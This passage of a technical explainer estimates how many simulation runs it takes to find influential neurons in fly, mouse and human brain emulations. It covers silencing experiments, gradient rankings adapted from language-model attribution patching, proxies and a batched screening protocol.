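The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Detecting an effect as large as the normal variation takes 16 runs per condition, an effect half that size takes 64, and an effect a fifth that size takes 400. The same set of intact runs can serve as the comparison for every silenced neuron.

Using the same seeds in both conditions makes the variation partly cancel. If the outputs with and without the change have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of runs falls to

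$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-\rho)}{d^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed drops from 64 to between 6 and 7, although a careful user would do at least ten, because the formula underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. In a chaotic network the correlation may be close to zero, in which case sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number of runs.

Testing many neurons requires more runs per condition. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 127,400 neurons that had no effect would produce about 6,400 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the user has to set a much stricter threshold, which raises the number of runs per condition from 16/d² to about 70/d².

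### Mouse and human brains

Mammalian-scale brain simulations already exist. *CerebroSim* (2026) lists a model of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It also lists a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The second model matches a human brain only in its number of neurons, and it has about a twentieth of the synapses in the estimate above.

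If such machines ran in real time, silencing each neuron in the mouse cortex in turn, with a one-second run for each, would occupy the whole machine for 104 days. The human-sized model would need 86 billion runs, which would take about 2,700 years. A human brain also has about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs of neurons, too many to test at any plausible speed. A gradient would still take only a few runs, if the machine could store the checkpoints.

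At this scale, perturbation is practical only for groups such as cell types or brain regions, or for a short list of neurons selected using a method that needs less computation. If the emulation were of a person, there might also be a moral reason to limit the number of runs.

### Paying for a proxy

Most of the computation for a proxy happens up front. The user has to run the emulation many times to generate training and testing data, then fit the proxy. After that, each new question takes one gradient computation in a model that may be far faster than the emulation.

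Suppose collecting the data for the proxy takes 10,000 plain runs and fitting it takes as much computing again, for a total equivalent to 20,000 runs. Compared with silencing each of the 127,400 neurons, the proxy saves computing from the first question. Compared with silencing only the 455 that fire, it takes 44 questions to make up for the initial computing. Compared with using surrogate gradients in the emulation itself, at seven runs per question, it takes nearly 2,900.

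These questions must also resemble the training data. A proxy fitted to runs with sugar may be wrong about odours, and the user would then need to run the emulation again and refit the proxy. So a proxy makes most sense for someone who plans to study one emulation for a long time or who can't get gradients from the simulator.

### What a gradient ranking misses

Research on language models suggests a compromise. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by attribution patching, then measure them by activation patching, starting from the top. If the gradient overestimates a component's effect, the user wastes one run and learns the true effect, but if it underestimates the effect, the user may never test the component. Underestimates therefore matter much more, and Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of them.

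One problem is saturation. When a language model's attention weight is already close to 1, a small change hardly affects it, although replacing the component entirely might cut the weight to almost nothing. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all components together, this takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

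A spike threshold causes a worse form of the same problem, and a similar fix might work. For each connection, the user could replay the receiving neuron's recorded input without that sender, see which spikes disappear or move, and use a surrogate gradient only for effects further downstream. Simulating one neuron takes about 1/127,400 of the work of a plain run, so testing all 15 million connections would take about as much work as 120 plain runs. This method would detect that removing a 170-synapse connection eliminates a spike, but it would not correct errors at later neurons.

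The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward sweep once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the scores. A brain doesn't have these layers, but a user could block one brain region or cell type at a time.

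In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, ranking components by attribution patching found the most important ones with less computing than any alternative, including patching components in random groups. The two corrections improved it further.

A good ranking can still contain large errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and measured effects in 14 combinations of a language model and a task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. In one model, the component with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th by the gradient estimate, so measuring only the top 20 would have missed it.

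Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the component itself. They therefore used second derivatives of the whole network, which describe how the slope changes, to flag and correct unreliable estimates. In one test, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

This correction assumes that the output has second derivatives, so it could work on a differentiable proxy but not on a hard threshold. The diagnosis is also unfavorable for spiking networks, where a signal meets another threshold at every downstream neuron.

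### Measuring a few neurons at random

Zhang and colleagues tested whether it helps to use some of a limited number of runs on a small sample from the whole ranking, instead of using them all on the components with the highest estimates. On a single prompt, many of the estimates are wrong in the same direction, so they measured the sample exactly and added its median error to the estimate for every component they had not measured. They used the remaining runs to measure the components at the top of the ranking.

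Across three language models and three tasks, this reduced the average error by 11% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the top of the ranking. The sample had to be representative. Instead using the median error of the top-ranked components to correct the others raised the average error in eight of nine cases.

Whether the sample is worthwhile depends on the task and on what the user wants to know. On one grammar task, measuring only the top 32 components reduced the error to 1% in about a third of the time the combined method took. On a task about working out whom a sentence refers to, the combined method was nearly eight times faster. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so someone who only wants a short list of important components gains little from the correction.

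In a fly emulation, the sample should come only from the neurons that fire.

### Screening the top 1,000 neurons

Suppose someone wants to find every fly neuron whose silencing changes a motor neuron's firing by at least one standard deviation. They have added background input that makes all neurons fire at about 2 spikes a second, so they can't skip the silent ones. They could proceed as follows:

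1. Compute surrogate gradients for 30 seeds and rank the neurons by the size of their average score.
2. Silence each of the top 1,000 neurons in turn, using new seeds.
3. Divide the other 126,400 neurons at random into 127 batches of about 1,000, and silence one batch at a time.
4. If a batch has an effect, split it and test the parts.

Testing 1,000 neurons individually, rather than 127,400, means the threshold for a discovery can be less strict, so about 48 runs per neuron are enough instead of 70. The new seeds matter because some neurons will have reached the top of the ranking through chance features of the original 30 seeds.

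| Step | Plain runs |
|---|---|
| Gradients, at up to 7 runs per seed | 210 |
| Unchanged runs for comparison | 48 |
| Silencing the top 1,000 neurons | 48,000 |
| Silencing 127 batches | 6,096 |
| Total | 54,354 |

At the speeds measured for this level of activity, the whole screen would take 6.4 days in Brian2 or 7 hours on Loihi 2, plus the time for any runs needed to split batches. Silencing all 127,400 neurons individually, with 70 runs each, would require 8.9 million runs. These would take 2.9 years in Brian2 or 48 days on Loihi 2. Shared seeds could reduce both totals.

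The batches are meant to catch important neurons that the gradient missed. Testing 1,000 of the low-ranked neurons individually would be a much weaker check, because even if none of them had an effect, as many as 0.3% of the low-ranked neurons (about 380) could still matter. The batches cover all 126,400 with about an eighth as many runs. Silencing 1,000 neurons at once is unlikely to disable the network, since Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly could still find most odour sources after losing 4,608 random neurons.

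Kramár and colleagues use a similar check. They patch many random subsets of the components they haven't measured, compare the results with and without each component, and calculate an upper limit on the effect of anything they missed. Their calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. This may not hold in a brain, where one neuron in a batch may cancel another's effect, or a neuron outside the batch may take over for one inside it. Regrouping the neurons at random and repeating the test would take another 6,096 runs and expose many of the cancellations. It would not reliably find neurons that have backups, because the backup will usually be in a different batch.

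The screen could also fail if the ranking is poor. In the pruning study, pruning by gradient scores worked poorly in spiking networks whose deep neurons rarely fired. If many batches have an effect, the ranking has missed too much, and the user should try another way of choosing the first 1,000, such as a proxy's gradients or the neurons' firing rates.
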